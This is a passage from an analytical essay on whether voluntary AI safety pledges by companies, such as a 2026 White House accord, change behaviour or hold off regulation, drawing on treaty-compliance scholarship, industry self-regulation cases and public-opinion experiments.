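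Trade provides a better test, because the rules became more demanding over time. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country accused of a breach could veto the ruling against it, and members authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, removed the veto and made permission to retaliate almost automatic. Downs and colleagues point out that this is what one would expect if deeper commitments require enforcement. Shipping followed a similar pattern. Limits on oil discharges from tankers at sea had little success for more than two decades, but almost all owners fitted expensive new ballast tanks once ports could detain ships that lacked them.

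The treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and cut strategic warheads by about 40% fit this argument less well, because they required large changes in behaviour but had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and his co-authors concede that these treaties may be exceptions, but doubt that they required as much change as they appear to, because the Soviet system was collapsing at the time. They also grant that new technology, prices, ideas and changes of government have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

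Their argument is therefore a good reason not to treat signatures, or even high compliance, as proof that an agreement had an effect, but it does not show that agreements are useless. The World Trade Organization was itself created by a written agreement, which governments used to change the consequences of a breach.

### Competing AI companies

For AI, the argument starts from competition between companies. Fauchet (2026) writes in an opinion article, *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, that a company with stricter standards than its rivals "simply falls behind them", so voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in an arms race, applied to release dates. Investors could make it worse if they value a company for being ahead, because a delay would then reduce its valuation as well as its sales. Suppose that their pressure raises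 the reward for being the only one to break the agreement from 5 points to 8. A breach would then have to lose the company more than 5 points, instead of 2, to keep it to its promise.

Companies also write many of these promises themselves, and a company that must later follow its own text has an obvious reason to make it undemanding. In the blog post *A Safety Promise Is Not a Safety Mechanism*, Freese (2026) objects that the same company sets the danger threshold, judges whether its model has crossed it, bears the cost of stopping and decides what happens next. She would still rather have such commitments than not.

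A consistent sceptic should therefore expect companies to keep easy promises, such as the board committees in the Joint Commitment, and to break demanding ones when nobody can punish them for it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a far more demanding commitment, in which developers would agree on limits to their models' capabilities and not cross them until they were better able to understand and monitor how AI behaves. Sceptics would expect companies to weaken this before signing or abandon it when one of them is about to take the lead.

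The comparison with states is imperfect, because Mearsheimer's argument rests on the absence of a higher authority and so does not apply to a company that a court can fine. The sceptic can reply that a pledge still makes no difference, because companies will test if the law makes testing worthwhile and won't if it isn't worthwhile, whether or not they have pledged to.

That reply leaves out cases in which a company's best choice depends on what its rivals do. A company that alone skips its tests might get all the blame from customers and regulators, whereas no company stands out if they all skip them. Suppose this lowers the payoff for being the only one to break the agreement from 5 to 2 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. Each company now does best by keeping the agreement if the other keeps it (3 against 2) and by breaking it if the other breaks it (1 against 0). A pledge with no penalty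 attached could then change behaviour by changing what each company expects the other to do. A signature would still be weak evidence of a company's intentions, and less convincing than published test results, because even a company that planned to break the agreement would prefer the other to keep it (2 instead of 1) and so would gladly sign.

### Whether anything could refute it

Critics complain that the sceptics' theory cannot be refuted. If a state complies with a treaty, sceptics can say the treaty suited its interests, and if it doesn't, they can say its interests changed. Anyone who infers interests from behaviour in this way can explain any outcome afterwards but cannot predict whether a state will comply.

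Downs and his co-authors wrote that trying to work out the character of all possible agreements would be hopelessly circular, so they looked instead for patterns they could observe. If enforcement did not matter, there should be many deep treaties without it. If it did, such treaties should be rare, and penalties should grow as the rules in a given field become stricter. Another test is what happens when enforcement weakens. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped working in 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. If enforcement matters, members should since have broken the more demanding trade rules more often. The result would be hard to interpret, however, because the American trade war with China had already begun.

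Goldsmith and Posner say they deliberately keep their picture of states simple, giving up some accuracy to explain a great deal from few premises. A state that kept obeying a burdensome rule after its interests and power had shifted, with no retaliation to fear, would count against their theory. Gray's paradox is harder to test, because his followers can say of any successful treaty that relations must already have improved. Payne, for example, attributes the progress on Russian nuclear arms to the collapse of the Soviet Union, but the treaty on intermediate-range missiles dates from 1987, four years before that collapse. A follower of Gray could point to the thaw under Mikhail Gorbachev instead, but would need evidence of that thaw other than the treaty.

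Good evidence that a written commitment affected an AI company's behaviour would be the company holding back a finished and profitable model because of a promise, while its rivals released theirs and no law or lawsuit prevented it from doing the same. The promise would have changed the company's incentives even if, as a sceptic might argue, the company was only protecting its reputation, because without a promise it could not have damaged its reputation by breaking one.

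## The view that voluntary pledges hold off regulation

Even if a voluntary pledge changes nothing inside a company, it may delay or prevent regulation. This is a more serious criticism than saying that pledges have no effect, because it implies that they leave the public worse off than if nobody had signed. It is also harder to prove, because it requires showing that a law would have passed without the pledge.

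Tom Wheeler complains that the Joint Commitment lets companies define their own oversight, which comes close to saying that it holds off regulation. He states the principle behind this complaint in *The empty national AI policy framework*, where he writes that "power does not regulate itself" and asks whether the rules for AI will come from those who wield its power or from democratic institutions. This is a good reason to call the accord inadequate, but the companies would have defined their own oversight without it too, so it leaves the public worse off only if it makes a law less likely or weaker. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, takes a similar position in *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026), that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it.

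If a pledge makes a law less likely, the harm depends on how likely the law was and how much the pledge achieves by itself. Suppose, for illustration, that a company runs 10 safety tests on each model, and that a pledge would raise this to 20 and a law to 40. If the law has a 50% chance of passing, the company will run 25 tests on average without the pledge. With the pledge, it will run 20 if the law fails and 40 if it passes, so the pledge lowers the average only if it cuts the law's chances to below 25%. If the law had less than a one-in-three chance to begin with, the pledge would raise the average even if it stopped the law from passing. But if the company signs and still runs only 10 tests, any fall in the law's chances lowers the average.

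### The bill that failed on the day of the signing

On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House signing, one senator's objection stopped a bill that would have made safety reviews of frontier AI compulsory. Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, had asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single member can block. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes what the bill would have done:

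- create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls;
- require developers to put safety plans in place and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release;
- require them to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies heading for the biggest stock-market flotations in history would really restrain themselves rather than maximise their value. At the time, the heads of several of those companies were having lunch with President Trump a few streets away.

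The timing is poor evidence that the accord killed the bill. Cruz objected before the White House released the text, although he may well have known it was coming. Roll Call also does not report him arguing that the companies had made a law unnecessary. He said that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, that he would prefer a role for "independent judges", that federal standards must also deal with the patchwork of state laws, and that Congress should not legislate hastily. He also spoke of the race with China.

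The bill had little chance of passing that September in any case, so the accord had very little to displace. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had described a Congress without a consensus and a president opposed to regulation. Everett and Gold reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the window for acting before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". On the morning of the signing, they wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that senators might not even manage to introduce a joint bill before the election. Republican senators kept Warner's bill and one other AI safety bill off the fast track that month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

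The accord was still useful to people who did not want a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson left the lunch without committing to any legislation and instead praised the industry's "statement of principles". Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Both men answered a question about law by pointing to a pledge, as one would expect if pledges displace regulation. But Trump had resisted regulation before the accord existed, so his remark shows that the accord gave him an argument, not that it changed his mind.

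If the accord displaces any legislation, it is more likely to do so in later negotiations, among politicians who had not yet decided. Cruz said he was still working on a bill on catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, called for compulsory testing in a newspaper article published that day. Schatz wanted the Senate to return to the subject after the election, and Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Warner would not give up.

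State law is also at risk. On 9 September, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 813, which provides for certifying independent AI evaluators, and AB 1405, which provides for a register of AI auditors. The accord came too late to stop either. But Cruz and the Trump administration have favoured overriding state AI laws with federal ones. If a federal law did so and left only voluntary measures in their place, it would remove existing rules. That loss would be much easier to trace than the loss of a bill that might never have passed.

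### Whether a promise reduces demand for a law

Politicians respond partly to pressure, so voluntary pledges might hold off regulation by reducing demand for it among the people who apply that pressure. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this with experiments on voters, activists and government officials. The researchers told participants about firms' voluntary environmental programmes and looked at how this affected their demand for government rules. The experiments covered six issues, including a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink. The conservation group Audubon helped with the study of activists.

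Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter rules. The effect on activists and officials is especially important because they do more than ordinary voters to get a bill written and passed. In an article for Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), Malhotra explained that a firm might therefore do more than the law requires to show citizens, campaigners and politicians that it is trying to solve the problem, and so reduce their support for costlier measures.

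The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. The Joint Commitment does not cover the whole industry. Amazon's Jeff Bezos was at the White House lunch, for example, but Amazon is not among the six companies that signed. An accord that covered every large American developer would probably do more for safety and more to weaken the case for a law.

*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) describes a Swiss survey experiment with 1,564 people, conducted around a national referendum on how Swiss firms should behave in other countries. About 60% supported state intervention to begin with. Self-regulation by companies lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially.

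This finding makes displacement less likely in the case of AI, because most Americans distrust the companies' leaders and many may not believe the accord. However, the features that would make an AI pledge more believable, such as outside auditors, are also the ones most likely to reduce demand for legislation. Survey respondents have to judge a programme from its description, and a programme can look serious on paper while achieving nothing. A believable pledge could therefore reduce demand for legislation without being an effective substitute for it.

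Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found the opposite effect in two studies of how people respond when companies adopt politically contested practices (cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry are typical examples). News of a company's change could increase support for a law requiring the same thing, depending on people's political orientation.

The two sets of results are compatible, because people can learn different things from a voluntary measure. They may learn that someone is handling the problem, which makes a law seem less urgent, or that the problem is real and companies can afford to fix it, which makes a law seem more reasonable. The kind of law probably matters too. Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring what the companies had already done, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went well beyond it. If that explains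 the difference, the Joint Commitment could increase support for compulsory audits and reduce support for Warner's 45 days of government access before release.

These experiments were about packaging, eggs and conduct abroad, and the evidence on AI is weaker. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that, in most of its statistical models, people who trusted the industry were less supportive of both softer and stronger AI regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust and support for regulation in the seven countries they studied. Even a consistent correlation would not show whether trust reduces the demand for rules or whether people who dislike rules are more willing to trust companies.

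In economic theory, at least, firms have a clear motive to restrain themselves voluntarily. Egorov and Harstad, in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model a contest between a firm, activists who can organise a boycott and, in one version, a regulator. If there is a regulator, the firm restrains itself to forestall regulation, and the activists boycott it to make regulation more likely. Without a regulator, the firm restrains itself to prevent or end a boycott. In the published version of the paper, self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. Whether the savings are worth the delay depends on how much damage the firm does in the meantime, and people disagree about how much that would be for frontier AI.

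### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

The best-documented pledge made under threat of regulation comes from the chemical industry. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the industry was already falling, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of it dropped from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that such codes appear in industries that citizens and governments think unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Citizens and governments now see AI companies in much the same way.

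In October 1989 the chemical industry's US trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe its ten principles and six codes, which contain more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to set up certain functions and employ certain specialists, but set no targets for cutting pollution. A firm could satisfy the code on pollution by redesigning its production process or using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress each year, and its chief executive signed the result. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any firm for falling short.

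King and Lenox used the programme to compare two theories. The first is that firms will shirk unless someone can punish them. The second is that embarrassment in front of other chief executives, new professional norms and shared expertise can achieve much of what punishment would. Their results favoured the first. In one analysis, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. In another, based on plants whose membership status changed, they found no significant effect, but few plants had changed status and the estimate was imprecise.

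In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger re-examined Responsible Care using data on 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001. In the 1990s, air pollution per employee, weighted by toxicity, fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants and by 2.6% a year at other plants. This simple comparison is a misleading measure of the programme's effect because firms chose whether to join.

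To deal with this selection effect, the researchers looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, and when Dow joins, its Louisiana plant enters the programme too, although nothing has changed there. If the programme works, the Louisiana plant should become cleaner than a similar plant whose owner had no such reason to join.

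On average, joining the programme did not reduce pollution. Members' plants did no better than comparable plants outside it, and in several versions of the analysis their toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7% to 9% higher. The average for all plants was falling by about 6% a year, so joining would have cancelled roughly a year of progress. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another, which may not hold in a large firm with shared engineers. But if expertise did spread this way, it should have made members look better than they did.

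Responsible Care therefore resembles the worst case in the arithmetic above, because it had no measurable benefit to offset the loss of any law it displaced. There is less evidence that it displaced one. Givel, a researcher whom Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite, used once-confidential documents from the association to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to "stave off regulations". If that was the aim, it had limited success, since Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, a year after the launch, to require technology standards for hazardous air pollutants. The law might have been stricter without Responsible Care, but the pollution data can't show whether it would have been.

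Both studies rely on data that exist only because Congress, after Bhopal, required plants to report their toxic releases to a public register. No such register covers the internal controls of AI companies, so an AI pledge could fail as completely as Responsible Care did and outsiders would be unable to measure the failure.

The industry responded to these findings by saying it had changed the programme. A spokesman told the Duke Chronicle in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new compulsory security programme had third-party verification. Basta, writing in a chemical trade magazine, granted that Responsible Care may have begun as a way to head off regulation, but thought its later compulsory and audited form remarkable. The data in both studies end before outside certification began, so their results are evidence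 against programmes without it. The Joint Commitment provides for outside auditors but lacks penalties, which was the other weakness Gamper-Rabindran and Finger identified.

Lenox told the student newspaper that the industry as a whole was getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. If he was right, a programme designed to calm the public could have weakened the public pressure that was one of the main causes of the improvement.

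### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators faced a similar crisis after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, but built a much stricter system. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams, including experienced staff from other operators, to inspect each plant. The operators' mutual insurer considers the institute's ratings when setting premiums. Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because an accident at one company's reactor could turn the public and the government against all of them. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) makes the general point that a whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. That gives good firms a reason to care how bad ones behave, but each firm is also tempted to leave the effort to the rest.

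The nuclear institute could counter that temptation by turning to the federal regulator. By the time King and Lenox wrote, the institute had twice given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of a plant. The commission could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored its peers therefore risked losing its right to run a reactor. The chemical association could threaten only expulsion, which it had never used for this purpose.

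The institute's case shows that strict self-regulation and a powerful public regulator can exist together. The institute did not replace the commission, and part of its authority came from being able to call on the commission. The case does not prove that self-regulation works. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries nearly every firm tends to adopt such a programme at the same time, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. Reactors might have become safer anyway, through new rules, better training or fear of another accident.

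AI companies may even need a law before they can seriously police one another. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit how far competitors can penalise each other for breaking an agreement. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow development, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI had broken antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. Whatever the merits of that case, a company's lawyers could reasonably advise against a pledge that its rivals would enforce with penalties.

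### Pledges as drafts of later law

Defenders of voluntary measures reply that practice often comes before law and makes the law easier to write. Legislators can see which requirements are workable, and companies that already meet them have less reason to object. California's SB 53 followed this pattern in 2025, when it required large developers to publish safety frameworks of a kind that several already had. The signatories of the Joint Commitment left room for law to follow their pledge, and Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, thought the industry could begin by working out what "self-imposed regs" it could operate within.

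Some companies might welcome such a law for selfish reasons. Dana and Nadler cite the economic argument that a firm may adopt costly standards to trigger tougher regulation and raise its rivals' costs. An AI company that already pays for outside audits loses little if its competitors have to pay for them too, and it may gain an advantage over smaller ones. This motive would make a pledge more likely to lead to a law, though not necessarily a good one.

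Not all supporters of the accord want it to lead there; Londono welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation. By contrast, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that governments accept an earlier offer of joint standards from AI executives, help write the standards alongside civil society, and make them enforceable. This would let governments use the companies' knowledge without leaving the final decision to them.

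Even if a law follows a pledge, the pledge may have displaced stronger rules. Warner's bill gave the government early access to models and set deadlines for reporting incidents, and the Joint Commitment does neither. If Congress made the accord's internal controls, outside auditors and board committees compulsory but left out early access and the reporting deadlines, the accord would have served as a draft of the law and might also have displaced its stronger provisions. The best evidence would be drafts of the Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar bill from before and after 29 September. Displacement would be hard to deny if the tougher provisions were in the early drafts and disappeared once the companies had signed, and the senators involved gave the accord as their reason. If those provisions were never there, or survived, the charge would be much weaker.

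## The view that commitments can work without penalties

Many international lawyers think that commitments can achieve a good deal without formal penalties. The more a pledge achieves by itself, the less harm it does if it displaces a law. These lawyers usually start with the American lawyer Louis Henkin's claim in *How Nations Behave* that almost all nations observe "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time". If that is true of states, which have no police force above them, it might also be true of AI companies.

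Henkin's claim is hard to test. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, share his optimism but point out that people keep repeating it without, as far as they know, offering evidence. They ask, for instance, how anyone would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey and Jordan against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They think the opposite claim, that states keep their word only when it suits them, is just as untestable. Still, Simmons, a political scientist, notes that some leading realists would admit that compliance is fairly widespread.

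Chayes and Chayes therefore treat both claims as working assumptions and prefer Henkin's because it is more useful for improving compliance. A realist can recommend only stronger threats or rewards, but sanctions are expensive and hard to organise, and it is doubtful that they work.

### Breaches that nobody planned

Scholars call Chayes and Chayes's account "managerial" because it treats most breaches as problems to sort out rather than offences to punish. In this account, officials follow rules by habit instead of constantly reassessing whether each treaty is worth keeping, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has to persuade colleagues who assume that the government will comply. When a state does fall short, the cause is more often unclear wording, a lack of capacity or the time that large changes take than a deliberate decision to break the rules.

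The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences was ambiguous about where countries could build early-warning radars. It required the radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that was still the edge. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade had similar gaps. It banned import quotas, so American lawyers under President Nixon arranged for Japanese steelmakers to limit their exports "voluntarily".

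Lack of capacity explains other failures. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported how much they used each year. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without technical help. Fines would not have provided that help. The treaty's members and secretariat worked to fix the problem instead, with some success.

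Chayes and Chayes also think a treaty can survive a fair amount of non-compliance. American police mostly ignore drivers who exceed the speed limit by less than ten miles an hour, and the system still works. They judge a treaty by whether breaches stay at a level the parties can accept.

This account describes many treaties well, but it does not show whether the commitments were worth keeping. Chayes and Chayes themselves mention the whaling convention, whose members kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Downs and colleagues similarly argue that high compliance may only show how little states promised. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution in Europe is also hard to explain under the managerial view. Its terms were clear and its members had years to prepare, yet some missed their targets, and a greater capacity to govern did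 not make states more likely to comply.

Of the three causes, unclear wording is the most obvious danger for the Joint Commitment, since each company decides what counts as "robust" controls. Google and Meta have plenty of money and staff, but they may lack knowledge. Methods for measuring how well a model is aligned are still imperfect, so a company could try hard and still fail to track alignment properly. Shared research would help with that more than a penalty would, but it would not stop a company that understands a risk from releasing the model anyway.

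### How an unenforced promise can bind

The most familiar informal pressure is reputation. A state that breaks its word may find it harder to reach new agreements. Chayes and Chayes argue that a treaty also changes how others see the same act. In their example, a Soviet missile-defence system would have prompted a limited American response if there had been no treaty, but building one in breach of the treaty would have damaged relations between the two countries on every issue.

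Other scholars doubt that reputation is so powerful. *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (Downs and Jones, 2002) argues that its effects are weaker and more complicated than the usual theory implies. Brewster asks whose reputation is at stake, since governments make the decisions but theorists usually assign the reputation to the state. A government can also have two reputations that conflict, as when it could stop a genocide abroad only by using force without the UN Security Council's approval. AI companies have the same problem, since delaying a model might please safety campaigners but disappoint investors, and a chief executive may care more about the investors.

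A written promise can also give critics a standard to cite. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 contained human rights provisions for Eastern Europe but was explicitly not legally binding. Chayes and Chayes nevertheless count human rights agreements among the important catalysts of the revolutions there in the 1980s. The 2024 Seoul commitments could help critics in a smaller way. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* lets companies change their approach but commits them to explain publicly what they changed and why. A journalist who notices an unexplained change can therefore point to a broken promise without proving that the new policy is dangerous.

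Some promises work by creating staff inside an organisation whose job is to carry them out. When the Reagan administration was developing space-based missile defences, it set up a legal unit in the Pentagon to check every planned test against the 1972 treaty. The unit was nominally independent of the people running the programme, and Chayes and Chayes write that it applied its rules conscientiously. The internal teams and board committees in the Joint Commitment are meant to do similar work.

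But the Pentagon's lawyers had the support of Congress, which had insisted on the stricter reading of the treaty. Their rules were also classified, so no Soviet lawyer had seen them, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted the same arrangement from Moscow. An AI company's internal team might likewise restrain the company without giving its rivals any reason to believe that it does.

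New organisations are weaker evidence that a commitment had an effect if their founders had them in mind before it was made. Seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. Five days later, four of them launched the Frontier Model Forum, a body for sharing safety practices, according to Ee and O'Brien in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. Five days is very little time to set up an industry body, so the commitments probably did not cause it, though both may have come out of the same talks.

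The best evidence that unenforced commitments change behaviour concerns how domestic groups use them. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons studied what happened after countries ratified the main human rights treaties, and tried to allow for governments choosing whether to ratify. She argued that ratification puts an issue on the national agenda, gives lawyers an argument in court, and encourages people to organise by making their demands look legitimate and more likely to succeed. She wrote that anyone hoping for other states to enforce these treaties would be "looking in vain for a long time".

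Simmons found the largest improvements in countries that were partly democratic or changing their system of government. The convention against torture, for example, made the most difference there. People in stable democracies already had most of the rights the treaties covered, so they had less to gain. People in entrenched dictatorships had good reason to want those rights but little chance of winning a court case or organising safely.

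Researchers disagree about the role of courts. *Preferences and Compliance with International Law*, a research review by Chilton and Linos, cites one study that found treaties improved some rights more in countries with independent judges, and another, on constitutional rights, that found no such benefit from courts. The review also describes governments that sign treaties for publicity. Senegal and Morocco had signed investment treaties with the United States by 1985 but had still not ratified them in 1990, because both were waiting for a suitable ceremony. A senator who asked whether a visit from an assistant secretary of state would be enough was told that it would.

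Simmons's findings suggest that a treaty on frontier AI would put uneven pressure on its members. American campaigners could sue, publish leaks and lobby Congress if their government ignored the terms, while Chinese citizens could do much less. That would give American negotiators a reason to want some other check on Beijing.

### Whether the public punishes a broken promise

In a democracy, this pressure works only if voters care whether their government keeps its commitments. Michael Tomz, a political scientist, tested this by telling some Americans that an embargo on Burma would violate international law. They were 17% more likely to oppose the embargo than people who weren't told this. In a later experiment on climate change, Tomz and Dustin Tingley found that support for trade sanctions on a polluting country was 14 percentage points higher if the country had broken a treaty, and support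 for publicly shaming it was 11 points higher.

Chilton and Linos report shifts of 4 to 20 points towards compliance across many American studies. Party loyalty may not cancel this effect. *Is There a Trump Effect?* describes an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition in which Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for making threats abroad and then backing down.

However, people may dislike the policy itself, not only the broken promise. In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2014) tried to separate the two reactions. The 2012 working paper describes a survey of about 3,500 people recruited online. They read about an invented American company, Arena Inc., that was losing sales of metal brackets to a cheaper European firm, and learned that the president had decided to restrict imports. Everyone read that the restrictions would protect jobs at Arena. Some also read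 that the restrictions would violate trade agreements and lead to a lawsuit at the World Trade Organization. Later in the survey, people gave their general views on trade.

| Respondents | Approved, with no argument against | Approved, told of the broken agreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.8% | 58.0% | −10.8 points |
| No opinion on trade | 73.5% | 59.5% | −14.0 points |
| In favour of free trade | 57.6% | 52.4% | −5.2 points |
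| Against free trade | 95.2% | 88.9% | −6.3 points |

Chaudoin concludes that a broken promise matters mainly to people without firm views on the policy. Opponents of free trade had got the policy they wanted and were unwilling to give it up over a treaty. Many supporters of free trade already disapproved of the policy, so the treaty only gave them another reason to object.

The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. Only the result for all respondents is clearly significant, and the drop among people with no opinion narrowly misses the usual threshold. Approval among people with no opinion also fell by 7.6 points when they were told only that the restrictions would have unspecified "adverse consequences". The difference between the effects of this argument and the treaty argument could be due to chance.

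In a follow-up with about 500 people, Chaudoin gave different reasons for not breaking the agreement. Approval fell by 10 to 12 points whether people read that the country would be breaking its word, that a court would find it in breach of international law, or that Europe would retaliate. Retaliation had the strongest effect, and the result for the broken word alone just missed statistical significance. Some of the public's dislike of broken agreements may therefore come from expecting a penalty, so that dislike is poor evidence that agreements work without one.

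All these experiments measured public opinion about governments, and a change in opinion need not change policy, as Chilton and Linos point out. Studies in countries such as Israel and Turkey, where international law is highly politicised, have also found some backlash against it. Chaudoin's result suggests that a president who broke an AI treaty to stay ahead of China would lose little support among voters who already put the American lead first, but more among those who had not made up their minds.

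### The case for voluntary AI commitments

Supporters of the White House accord say it is fast, flexible and a first step. Speed is the easiest of these claims to defend, because six companies signed on the same day that one senator's objection stopped a bill on safety reviews. Signatories such as Zuckerberg have described the accord as a first step, and so has Londono of the Cato Institute.

Treaty law supports the argument for flexibility. Chayes and Chayes note that detailed rules create loopholes and need constant revision, whereas a broad standard can adapt to cases its drafters did not foresee. The 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests is two or three pages long, while the later treaty on strategic arms is as long as a telephone book. On this view, the accord's single page could be an advantage in a field that changes every month. But Chayes and Chayes recommend broad standards where people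 have some confidence in those who will apply them, and most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies.

Some agreements have also started weak and been strengthened later. In 1979, European and North American governments agreed only in general terms to cooperate on air pollution that crosses borders. They added limits on sulphur dioxide in 1985 and on nitrogen oxides in 1988. An AI pledge could develop in the same way, but if the first limits also took six years, companies might release many generations of models before then.

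A pledge is more useful as a first step if its terms are specific enough for someone else to enforce later. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) discusses promises of the form "if a model can do this, we will have these safeguards in place". Companies made the first such promises voluntarily, but a regulator could adopt the same wording. The 2023 White House commitments were less helpful in this respect because they did not specify how safety test results should affect the decision to release a model. Ee and O'Brien could not tell at the time whether the commitments would help or block regulation.

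Even the Cato Institute does not present the accord as a complete answer, and Londono writes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. One is whether federal or state governments should make the rules, which no company pledge can settle. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published four days before the article on the accord, Londono (2026) argues that a federal AI law could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it replaces the patchwork of state laws. Londono therefore defends self-regulation but also sees a place for a statute, though one that would override rules such as California's.

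### Secrecy, few competitors and high stakes

Frontier AI is a hard test for informal pressure because much of what companies do is secret, a few companies dominate the field, and the rewards for being first are enormous. Suppose that breaking a promise would save a company $100 million, and that exposure would cost it $500 million in lost customers and staff. If money were all that mattered, the company would keep its promise only if the chance of exposure were above 20%, and secrecy could easily push the chance below that. If breaking the promise also won the company a lead worth $1 billion, doing so would be profitable even if exposure were certain.

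When an industry has few companies, exposure does less harm to one that breaks a commitment, because angry customers have few others to turn to. But six companies can watch one another more easily than 600 can, and their staff move between them and talk.

The Cold War offers some encouragement, since it had only two main rivals and the stakes were very high. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union clearly breached the missile-defence treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. After years of argument, it admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The treaty stayed in force throughout, and Chayes and Chayes use the case to show that a treaty can survive a serious violation.

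Yet the United States could see the radar, and it made progress on future arms agreements depend on a solution. The treaty had no formal penalty, but the Soviet Union risked losing those agreements. Dai similarly notes that the expectation of punishment helped sustain some American–Soviet arms agreements that had no enforcement provisions. By contrast, Iraq built up a secret nuclear weapons programme despite its treaty obligations. Companies in the United States, West Germany and other countries supplied the programme despite those countries' export controls, and inspectors uncovered the companies' role only after the 1991 Gulf War.

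Reputation can matter even when the stakes are high. Theorists usually measure the harm a state suffers from a breach by the future treaties it is excluded from, which is a small loss when its security is at risk. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* proposes that a violation can also lead other states to see the violator as a threat. A breach would then do the violator more harm in security matters, but only if others found out about it.

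Secrecy weakens critics and campaigners in the same way, because they cannot cite a promise against conduct they don't know about. Internal staff can see what the company is doing, but whether they can stop it depends on who can overrule or dismiss them. Under the Joint Commitment, they answer only to their own company.

The tolerance that Chayes and Chayes recommend is also harder to justify for the most dangerous models. Police can let most speeding drivers go because a few of them do limited damage. But if a single model could help someone make a biological weapon, five companies keeping their promises would not make up for one releasing it.

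## The view that design decides: detection, penalties and incentives

Some people take a position between the sceptics and those who think promises can work without penalties. They think a commitment binds when others would probably notice a breach and the party responsible would then lose more than it gained. Two rivals might therefore keep one agreement and break another, depending on the terms and on what each can see of the other's conduct. This reasoning comes from the theory of repeated games, in which the parties face the same choice many times. The theory shows roughly how much detection an agreement needs and how large the penalty must be.

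### When restraint pays

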